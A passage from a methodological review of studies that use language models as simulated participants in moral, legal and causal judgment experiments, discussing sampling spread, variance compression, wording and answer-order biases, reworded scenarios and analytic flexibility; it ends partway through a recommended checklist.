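The improvement also comes almost entirely from the contrast between good and bad. If we sort the nine acts into good and bad and give each act the average human rating for its group, the average gap is 0.35. After rescaling, GPT-4o-mini's finer distinctions reduce that gap by about 0.03 points.

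Adjusting the model's ratings with a straight line of positive slope can't change the order of two acts or separate two acts with the same score. GPT-3.5 would still be harsher than people on killing in war relative to other acts, and the coaches' ratings would not be fixed. The line may also not fit new scenarios if the model exaggerates some kinds of wrongdoing more than others. Checking this would require human ratings of at least a sample of the new scenarios.

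## Sampling one model many times on everyday moral dilemmas

One rating per scenario from a model can track the human average, but it can't show how much people disagree. To compare disagreement, researchers ask a model the same question many times and treat each reply as a simulated participant. Russo and colleagues did this with everyday dilemmas, asking the model about each one as many times as there were human verdicts on it.

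The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because language models' training data includes much of this forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post as a neutral summary. They then asked it three times whether the summary came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma.

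The score for each dilemma is the absolute difference |p − q|, where p is the share of people who judged the behavior acceptable and q is the share of the model's replies with that answer. If the answer is "acceptable" for 20 of 32 people and in 30 of 32 replies, the score is 0.31.

Russo and colleagues tested ten models from six families. At temperature 1, three OpenAI models had the smallest average gaps, from 0.23 to 0.25, and the other seven had gaps of 0.29 to 0.34. A "council" that drew each reply from a randomly chosen model did slightly better, at 0.22. The models came close to people on dilemmas where more than 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council, because the models mostly gave one verdict, usually "acceptable".

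The models also mentioned a narrower range of values in their reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The "pluralistic moral gap" of the title refers to the differences in both verdicts and values.

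Some of the gap in verdicts may arise because people and models read different texts. In one published example, a 20-year-old supervisor gives her 16-year-old sister a disciplinary write-up at work, and the family takes sides. Forum readers knew whom they were judging, but the model had to guess, because the prompt is about whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable and the summary doesn't say which person wrote the post.

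### How large a gap to expect

Even a perfect substitute for the human sample would not score zero, because two random samples from the same population rarely give exactly the same share. If a fraction *p* of the population would say "acceptable" and each sample has *n* answers, the expected gap is approximately

noise floor ≈ 2 √[p(1 − p) / (πn)]

For MoCa's 25 answers, this gives 11 percentage points when the population is evenly split, as mentioned earlier, and 5 points when 95% agree. With 32 answers, the gaps are about 10 and 4 points. Even a model that matched the population perfectly would therefore show a gap more than twice as large on the most divided dilemmas as on the clearest ones. Russo and colleagues don't report how much two groups of people would differ, and they don't correct for sampling noise.

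A correction would hardly change their main result, though, because chance inflates the average gap mainly when the true gap is small. If a model's true share is 30 points away from people's, chance lowers the measured gap about as often as it raises it, and the average stays close to 30. Chance therefore can't explain the 34-point gap on the most divided dilemmas.

A more revealing comparison is between the models and the two simple programs from the MoCa section, one that always gives the majority's verdict and one that always answers half and half. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each of five bands of agreement, so we can estimate how both programs would score. The figures below are in percentage points and use the midpoint of each band.

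| People who share the majority verdict | Two groups of 32 people | Always the majority verdict | Always half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 65% | 9.5 | 35 | 15 |
| 75% | 8.6 | 25 | 25 |
| 85% | 7.1 | 15 | 35 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 5 | 45 |
| Average | 7.9 | 25 | 25 |

Both programs average 25 points, the same as GPT-4o-mini, so an average gap of 0.25 says very little by itself.

Breaking the results down by how much people agreed is more informative. The OpenAI models were close to people on the clear dilemmas and 34 points away on the most divided ones, so they behaved more like the first program, with some variation added. Any model that nearly always gives one verdict will show a gap that grows as people disagree more, even if it always picks the majority's verdict. The growing gap is therefore evidence that the models' replies vary too little, not that the models misjudge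 hard cases.

### What the randomness varies

The variation among a model's replies comes from the way it picks tokens. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score zᵢ, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

If "acceptable" scores 3 points higher than "unacceptable" and no other token is possible, the model outputs "acceptable" 99.8% of the time at temperature 0.5, 95% at temperature 1 and 82% at temperature 2.

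Temperature changes how strongly the model favors its preferred answer, and the same setting applies to every dilemma, however much people disagree about it. If a researcher chose a temperature that reproduced an 82–18 split among people on one dilemma, it would also make the model's answers vary on dilemmas that people find clear.

In a human sample, each answer comes from a different person, who brings the same convictions to the next question. Suppose the same 40% of people reject each of two similar acts, so 40% reject both. Suppose a model also rejects each act in 40% of separate conversations. If we pair its replies at random, it rejects both acts in only 16% of the pairs (0.40 × 0.40). The model's replies match the human percentages on each question, but they don't represent a population of people with consistent views.

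Asking more often doesn't help with this. It reduces only one of several sources of error. If a researcher wants to know how language models in general answer a question, the variance of the measured share is roughly

variance = σ²(model) + σ²(wording) + q(1 − q)/n

where the first two terms reflect how much the share changes from model to model and from one wording to another. Only the last term shrinks as the number of replies *n* grows. Say the share is 60% and the choice of model and wording together shift it by a standard deviation of 10 points. With 30 replies, the total error has a standard deviation of about 13 points. A thousand replies reduce it to 10, and a million would leave it there.

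### A thousand runs of one prompt

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) show in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* that a large sample can be misleading. They gave text-davinci-003 the materials of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments. They ran each study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1.

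Park and colleagues could not analyze six of the 14 studies as planned because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had a right answer. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people thought it permissible to push the large man in the trolley problem. The model never gave that answer in 1,030 runs, or in 982 further runs in which the prompt gave it a random age, religion and education. In a scenario where a company chairman knowingly harmed the environment for profit, the model assigned him the maximum blame on a seven-point scale in every run, while only about half of the human participants did so.

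The model's political self-description was just as uniform. It chose the strongly conservative option in 1,026 of 1,030 runs, or 99.6%, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point by the usual formula. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, it chose the strongly liberal option in 99.3% of runs. The model had almost always picked whichever option came last. The first 1,030 runs measured its answer to one prompt very precisely but could not show that the answer depended on the order of the options.

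Six of the nine uniform answers that Park and colleagues tested, including the verdict on pushing the man, still appeared in at least 90% of the runs after they reversed the order of the options. Option order therefore doesn't fully explain the uniformity, but a researcher can't tell which uniform answers depend on the order without changing the prompt.

### Narrow spreads in moral and legal experiments

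Text-davinci-003 is an old model, and its uniformity might have been peculiar to its family. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, checked this with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They repeated eight experiments, and in most of these they collected 100 replies from each model. They also raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2, because its replies had hardly varied at 1.

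The models' answers were generally less spread out than people's, a pattern known as variance compression. The table gives the average standard deviation among answers to the same version of a story. The rows use different units, so the last column is the one to compare.

| Experiment | People | Average of the models | Models relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for a harmful side effect | 1.32 | 0.30 | 23% |
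| Praise for a helpful side effect | 1.41 | 0.77 | 55% |
| Whether a deception is permissible | 0.53 | 0.23 | 43% |
| Hindsight bias, one outcome shown | 1.62 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Hindsight bias, both outcomes shown | 9.99 | 7.19 | 72% |
| Causation | 1.97 | 1.43 | 73% |
| Relevance of moral concerns | 1.23 | 1.01 | 82% |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 1.58 | 1.36 | 86% |
| Whether consent was valid | 10.85 | 9.40 | 87% |

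Despite these averages, Gemini Pro varied more than people did on praise and on moral concerns, and GPT-4 varied more than people did on consent.

The moral ratings that Schröder and colleagues collected are a more extreme case. For the nine scenarios whose averages appeared in the previous section, the standard deviation was between 1.17 and 1.99 for people's ratings and at most 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini's.

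Variance compression also makes effects look larger. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the mean ratings of two versions of a story differ by one point and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. If the standard deviation is a third as large, the same difference gives a d of 1.5. A researcher who planned a human study around a d of 1.5 would recruit about 8 people per group, but if the real effect is 0.5, the study needs about 64 per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

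In the hindsight experiment with one outcome, participants judged a person's conduct after learning either that it had ended badly or that nothing had happened. The largest human effect was d = 0.83, while the statistically significant effects among the models ranged from d = 1.43 to 5.97.

The narrow spread is only part of the reason, because the models' averages can also be more extreme than people's. In the original experiment on side effects, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the side effect was good. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "intentionally" every time in the harmful case and never in the good one, a difference of 100 percentage points, compared with 59 for people.

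More varied replies would not have fixed every disagreement. In the causation experiment, people judged a rule-breaker to be more of a cause when the outcome needed both people's actions, and less of one when either action would have been enough. Almeida and colleagues found that all four models showed the same tendency as people in the first case, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also treated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in the second.

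The models' answers differed from people's in a similar way in the consent experiment. People rated consent slightly more valid when someone was capable of thinking a decision through but hadn't bothered than when the person had thought carefully. The models rated it less valid. GPT-4's answers had more than enough spread, but its averages still did not follow the human pattern, so researchers have to check the spread and the averages separately.

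### Who gets the kidney, and who flips a coin

Offering an answer that means "I can't choose" is one way to let a single respondent express doubt. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether models would use such an answer. In their stories, two patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents need the only available kidney. Each model responded to the same 14 pairs 60 times.

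At first, each model had to choose one of the two patients. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of human answers differed from the most common human choice. The models differed from their own most common choice less often, from 0.24% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Raising the temperature made little difference to GPT-4o. Even at temperature 2, it gave the same answer every time on 12 of the 14 pairs, though the researchers ran only ten repetitions at that setting.

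A model can also give nearly the same answer every time and still disagree with most people. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people favored the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer in 92% of its replies to one such pair.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference.

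*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found almost the reverse. Its stories involved two patients, only one of whom had damaged their health, for example by heavy drinking. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient who had not, 3.2% gave it to the one who had, and the rest chose a random draw. Most of the 19 model configurations chose the random draw in nearly every reply, including when the researchers called it flipping a coin.

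Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their stories, in which the patients differ only in a past behavior that the models judge unfair to hold against anyone. Whether or not they are right, models evidently don't always avoid the coin flip. In both studies, a model tends to repeat the same answer. Sixty replies of "flip a coin" are as uniform as sixty votes for the younger patient. They all express one policy of treating the patients equally, so they don't reproduce the spread of answers in a population where two thirds would choose a particular patient and most of the others would draw lots.

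Variation between models was much greater in the follow-up. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit and never drew lots. Pooling several models, as Russo and colleagues did with their council, therefore adds a kind of variety that sampling one model repeatedly can't. But a mix of companies' products won't necessarily match the range of opinions in a population.

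Dickerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They reply that they are studying what happens when many users consult the same system, not treating the model as a population. In that situation, it matters whether everyone gets the same answer to a question that divides people. This is a good reason to measure the spread of a model's replies, but it doesn't support studies that count the replies as participants.

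### Combining model answers with human ones

Simulated participants are easier to justify when a researcher needs only an average effect, such as how much a bad outcome increases blame, because a model can forecast an average without reproducing the spread around it. In the deception experiment, GPT-4's average answers to nine versions of the stories correlated at 0.96 with people's. The human study was still an unpublished manuscript, so the model was probably not just recalling published results.

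However, the simulated sample reproduced the Many Labs 2 finding in only three of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyze. The consent experiment shows that a model can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Forecasts like these can help a researcher choose which experiment to run, a use close to the one Dillion and colleagues proposed in 2023. For confirming a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues would also require some human answers, which the researcher uses to correct the model's.

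Critics cited by Schröder and colleagues object that if a simulation always needs human data to validate it, one could simply use the human data. A mixed design is a partial answer, because it can need fewer human answers than a study without a model. The researcher runs the model on a large set of stories, gives a random selection of them to people, and calculates

estimate = (model's average on all stories) + (average of human minus model on the selected stories)

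Suppose the model's average share of "acceptable" is 0.70 over 1,000 stories, and on 50 randomly selected stories people's shares are on average 0.12 lower than the model's. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. The model's bias cancels out as long as the selection is random, the prompt and model stay the same throughout, and the researcher hasn't used the 50 human results to tune the prompt.

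How much this saves depends on how well the model predicts the differences between stories. Suppose the human shares have a standard deviation of 0.25 across stories and the model's errors have one of 0.15. Human answers to 50 stories alone would give a standard error of 0.035. Adding the model's answers to 1,000 stories would lower it to 0.023, assuming those answers vary as much as people's. Reaching that precision with human answers alone would take about 120 stories. If the model's errors instead had a standard deviation of 0.30, adding its answers would make the estimate less precise than using the 50 human results alone.

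If a model always gives the same reply to a dilemma, using it does not reduce the number of people a researcher needs for that dilemma. Subtracting a constant from people's answers does not change how spread out they are. The method relies on differences that the model predicts, and this model predicts none among people who read the same story.

Matching the whole distribution is harder than correcting an average. To attempt it, Russo and colleagues sampled a profile of values for each reply, drawing on the values people tended to mention in their reasons on the same topic. They then told the model to judge by that profile. The average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 on dilemmas with little agreement.

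An average gap of 8 points is about what two groups of 32 people would show. The 5-point gap on evenly divided dilemmas is harder to believe. Even if a model's probability equaled the observed human share on every one of these dilemmas, chance variation in its 32 replies would put it about 7 points off. A 5-point gap is possible if these dilemmas drew roughly twice as many verdicts as the average one, or if the profiles made the replies vary less than independent draws would. Russo and colleagues also built the profiles from all the comments in the dataset, including those that supplied the verdicts used for scoring. Testing profiles built from one set of dilemmas against verdicts from another would show how much of the improvement carries over.

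Dickerson and colleagues did separate the two. They trained four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more decisions per person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77% on choices between two patients, and from 45% to 66% when the coin flip was a third option. But a decision tree, a much simpler program fitted to the same data, scored 78% and 64%, so the language model added little to the information already in the human decisions.

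After training, the models also flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice. They did not flip on more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt described only the patients, and two people can respond differently to the same pair.

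## Experiments that reword the question or change the scale

When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, text-davinci-003's self-reported politics changed from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A model's answer should stay the same after a change like this, which leaves the question's meaning intact, but it should change if the meaning does, even when only one word of the story is different. Researchers need to test for both, because a program that always prints "No" would pass the first test.

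### One word that changes the act

Schröder and colleagues tested whether ratings change with a scenario's meaning. They rewrote 30 moral scenarios from the 2023 collection, keeping most of the words but changing the act. In one case they changed a single letter, so that a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 to 4. They warned both people and models in the instructions that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not errors.

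Here are six of the changes, with the average ratings before and after:

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
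| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's never did, although it condemned killing rats much less than killing cats.

The researchers ran the same test on three other models. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its developers say it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

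| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

On the original wording, all four models' ratings look almost the same as people's. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations between model and human ratings drop to between 0.46 and 0.64. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning, so they rate a sentence that reads like a familiar misdeed as they would rate the misdeed itself.

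The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's did, and with only 30 scenarios, the correlations between their original and reworded ratings were not significantly higher than people's. The researchers therefore also fitted straight lines predicting the reworded ratings from the original ones. For each model, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for Centaur). Both models respond to the new meaning, but differently from people.

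Centaur's results are also nearly the same as those of the model it was built from, so training on millions of human responses evidently did not make it respond to these changes. Thirty sentences written to make language models fail are enough to refute a claim about *any* experiment, but they don't measure how often Centaur fails on ordinary ones.

People are not a perfect standard of careful reading here either. They still gave a positive rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them presumably missed the change or assumed that he wanted to go there. They also disagreed more about the new versions, and the standard deviation was larger in 28 of the 30 scenarios. An average near zero can therefore mean that people found the act neutral, that they were split, or that they did not know what to make of it. A model that gives a confident rating to a sentence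 about a husband who keeps his wife from "interacting with aliens" will be far from the human average whether or not it understood the sentence. This doesn't explain how GPT-4o-mini rated the scenario about the prisoners, though, because the new meaning there is clear.

These models are old by now, and the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. However, being stronger did not help within this group. GPT-4o-mini ranked highest of the four on a public chatbot leaderboard and moved the least.

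### Answering "no" whichever way the question is put

A model's answer can also change when it shouldn't. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas. According to the preprint, a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas in the first study, and the second had 490 participants. In moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction over action more often than people did, a tendency called omission bias. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

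The second study also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have. The phrasing of the question therefore influenced these models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same.

A bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no" can produce the same answer. If a nurse asks a model, "Should I report my colleague?", either bias could lead it to answer "no". Asking "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" separates the two. A model biased toward inaction will now answer "yes", while a model biased toward the word "no" will answer "no" again, which now means reporting the colleague. Cheung and colleagues found both biases.

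This matters for the causal stories too, because MoCa and the BIG-bench task use only one wording for each question. Qwen2.5-3B answered "No" to almost every BIG-bench story, but with a single wording we can't tell whether it was biased against calling anything a cause or against the answer "Yes" itself.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the effect in ten recent models by asking both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when "no" is. Then

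stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

The bias and the stance both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Then p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.90, so the bias is −0.60, a strong pull toward "no". The stance is 0.20, which corresponds to endorsing the action 60% of the time. A researcher would have reported 30% endorsement after asking only about approval, or 90% after asking only about opposition.

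A model that seems biased toward "no" may instead favor whichever option comes last. Huang therefore also varied whether "yes" or "no" was printed first, which separates the bias due to the word from the bias due to its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning off had the largest bias, at −0.91, of which −0.70 was due to the word and −0.21 to the position.

Swapping the question and the order of the answers misses some biases. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 and would pass such a test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict, the model showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict: it tended to say it approved when asked about approval and opposed when asked about opposition. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had offset this in the original format.

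All 23 model configurations that Huang tested had at least one such bias, and newer models were not reliably better. The best remedy may be to avoid fixed answer choices. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words and used a separate model to classify them. These classifications agreed well with the models' ratings of the same actions on graded scales, with a median correlation of 0.87.

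### Irrelevant passages and the order of questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the question the same but put an irrelevant passage or image before it. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In some tests, the word "Later" linked the passage to the moral scenario that followed. The researchers read the models' token probabilities directly, so the shifts they report are not sampling noise.

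In scenarios where both options break a moral rule, such as deciding whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the passages changed the probability of choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The average uses absolute changes, so rises and falls do not cancel out.

Net changes are more informative when one option is clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right choice by almost 30 points for Llama 3.2 3B, the largest drop of any model. But in every model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral passages did, so at least 20 points of Llama's drop came from putting any passage before the scenario, whether or not it was unpleasant.

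The mood of the passage clearly mattered in a different test, where models judged everyday behaviour as good, acceptable or wrong. Gemma 3 4B answered "wrong" more often after an unpleasant passage, by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one. On long posts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used, some shifts were still large, but their direction varied between models.

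Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in two of them it made the effect larger. Reasoning did not help Qwen3 4B much either, apparently because the model treated the irrelevant passage as part of the scenario. After a passage about an untidy roommate, its written reasoning included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and took this into account in choosing an action. This reading is not unreasonable, since both the passage and the scenario use "you".

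Shaw and colleagues tested mostly small models, and the one larger model, GPT-4.1, consistently showed smaller effects. They did not test people, so their results show that some models are unstable but not that these models are less stable than people. Psychologists have reported that people also respond to their surroundings, becoming more helpful around the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, but critics dispute such experiments.

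*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeats a set of 2019 experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and does have human answers for comparison. In one part, a man and a woman have each carved up a pig, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a butcher. Respondents rate how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the remark is. Other versions concern firefighters and construction workers.

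Whether the man or the woman came first in the comparison had no significant effect on people's answers. The effect size (generalized eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.002 for people, 0.12 for Claude and 0.27 for GPT-4o. The effect also varied widely across professions for the models, but not for people.

In a version about doctors, the order had no effect on anyone's ratings. This is weak evidence that order doesn't affect Claude, because Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four questions in 99.5% of its replies, which left little room for its ratings to change.

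In another experiment, people and language models estimated the probability that a man, rather than his female colleague, was the doctor, and revised the estimate after learning which of them had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions. The order of the questions affected the models' revised estimates more than people's. The rank-biserial correlation, which measures how consistently answers in one condition exceed those in the other, was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude.

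These figures exaggerate the practical difference. Claude's revised estimate was 100% in every reply when the question about surgery came first, and typically 95% when it came last. Variance compression inflates order effects as it does other effects. Claude's answers vary so little that a gap of about five points separates the two sets almost completely.

### Judgments about rules

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars and wrote that previous conclusions about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That claim is too strong for at least one kind of judgment.

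*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) studies how people and models decide whether someone has broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who enters with a well-trained guide dog violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer with an unruly monkey violates the purpose but not the text. Each story has four versions, covering every combination of violating or not violating the text and the purpose.

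In Study 1B, the researchers tested Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with four system prompts (general instructions that come before the question) and a reversed scale, on which 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". A model that simply tended to choose high numbers would give the opposite verdict on the reversed scale.

Rewording the question and changing the scale both affected the ratings. But violating the rule's text and violating its purpose each made all four models more likely to answer that the rule was broken, under every prompt and on both scales. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.77.

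The direction of the effects stayed the same across prompts, scales and sets of stories, but their size varied. The estimated effect of violating a rule's text ranged from 1.75 to 2.72, and that of violating its purpose from about 0.8 to 1.2. A researcher can therefore use any of these set-ups to test whether a rule's text affects the models' judgments, but the estimated size of the effect will depend on the set-up.

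In a related experiment, the researchers told the models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. Actual time pressure shifts people's attention from the text of a rule to its purpose. Some models' answers also changed with these instructions, but the changes were smaller than the effects of text and purpose and depended much more on the prompt and the scale.

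There are two reasons to be cautious about the high correlations. In half of the cases, text and purpose support the same verdict. This makes those cases easy, and easy contrasts raise the correlation, as they do for moral ratings. The researchers also stopped a run if the model failed an instruction-following check. This left about 61% of the possible answers for Gemini 3 Flash, so its results describe only the runs in which it handled the format.

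The same study also bears on whether models respond to meaning. The researchers wrote new versions of the stories that no model in their first experiment could have seen in training. Unexpectedly, people gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, and so did every model. If the models had merely matched the new stories to familiar text, there is no obvious reason they would follow this unplanned difference.

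This seems to conflict with the results on reworded moral scenarios, but the two tasks differ. The rule stories state the rule and its purpose outright, while the moral scenarios require a model to notice that one word has made a familiar sentence strange. The models in Study 1B are also newer. Running them on the 30 reworded scenarios would show which of these differences matters.

### What a scale does to causal judgments

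For causal stories, the response scale can change the question people are answering. Many of the experiments behind MoCa used rating scales, while MoCa uses "Yes" or "No" answers.

Suppose that five people rate how much Billy caused an outcome from 1 to 7, and that each of them would answer "Yes" to the plain question if their rating is 4 or higher. These invented ratings show what happens when a detail of the story changes:

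| Ratings before | Ratings after | Average | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5.0 → 6.0 | 80% → 80% |
| 3, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 → 4.6 | 40% → 100% |

The "Yes" answers stay the same where the ratings change more, and become unanimous where the ratings change less. A model could therefore match people's sensitivity to a detail on one scale but not on the other.

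Someone who chooses 4 on the rating scale may be sure that Billy contributed a moderate amount, or may have no idea whether he contributed at all. A separate question about confidence would distinguish the two. Without one, a model and a person can appear to agree when one 4 means a moderate contribution and the other means uncertainty.

The article in front of "cause" also matters. In the story about the short circuit, a person can consistently call both the red wire and the black wire *a* cause, so 90% of people might say this about the red wire and 60% about the black one. But if the question is which wire was *the* cause, a consistent person can name only one, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. People who think that both wires mattered now have to choose, and they have a reason to choose the red wire because it was out of place. A model's answers about "a cause" will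 therefore seem too little affected by norms if researchers compare them with people's answers about "the cause".

There is some evidence that models answer more consistently on graded scales than on yes/no questions. Huang asked for ratings in 24 forms that varied the scale's range, its direction and the wording. The resulting stances typically differed between forms by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while reversing a yes/no question shifted the answers by up to 0.91. This comparison favours ratings, but it exaggerates the difference because it sets a typical spread against an extreme case. The dilemmas were moral, and causal ratings may behave differently.

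### How many set-ups one study allows

With so many choices that affect the answers, a researcher could try several and report the one that agrees best with people. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much room there is for this. The material was two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on feelings toward Black and white Americans, which 85 people had completed. Cummins had models simulate these people and varied only four things:

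- the model, with either its temperature or its reasoning effort (28 combinations)
- how much the prompt revealed about the person (three levels)
- whether the questions came all at once, one questionnaire at a time or one by one (three options)

That makes 28 × 3 × 3, or 252 set-ups, and a reviewer would have had little reason to object to most of them. People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulated samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

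With only 85 people in the sample, chance accounts for part of the mismatch. When Cummins split the people into two random halves, the correlations in one half typically differed from those in the other by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones (0.26).

Sampling error is a less likely explanation in Cummins's other study, which used survey answers from 500 people. It revisited a well-known 2023 paper in which GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations among political and demographic survey answers. In that paper, the human and simulated patterns had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 alternative set-ups, and the 53 that gave usable results had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

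Researchers also can't look up the best set-up and reuse it. In the questionnaire study, set-ups that ranked the participants more accurately tended to do slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires. Cummins also tried choosing the best set-up on half of the participants and testing it on the other half. On the first half, it gave a correlation of 0.169, almost the same as the true value of 0.165. On the second half, it gave −0.02, while the true value was 0.357. The same procedure worked much better with the 500 survey respondents, where the agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

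A vignette study offers at least as many choices. Two wordings of the question, two answer orders, three response scales, three temperatures and four system prompts make 144 set-ups, before the researcher chooses a model or a measure of agreement. Persona prompts and translations would multiply that number further.

### A check with several wordings

Cummins recommends deciding on the set-ups in advance and showing how the result varies across them. Combined with the reworded scenarios, this suggests a check that any vignette study could include:

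1. Before running the model, write several forms of each question that should mean the same thing. Reverse the question, swap the order of the answers and change the system prompt.
2. Write a second version of some stories in which a small edit changes the meaning.
3. Collect human answers to the edited stories and to at least some of the alternative forms.
4. Ask the model every form in a separate conversation, and convert the answers so that a high value always means the same verdict.
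5. Report the median agreement with people and its range over all forms, along with the two figures below.

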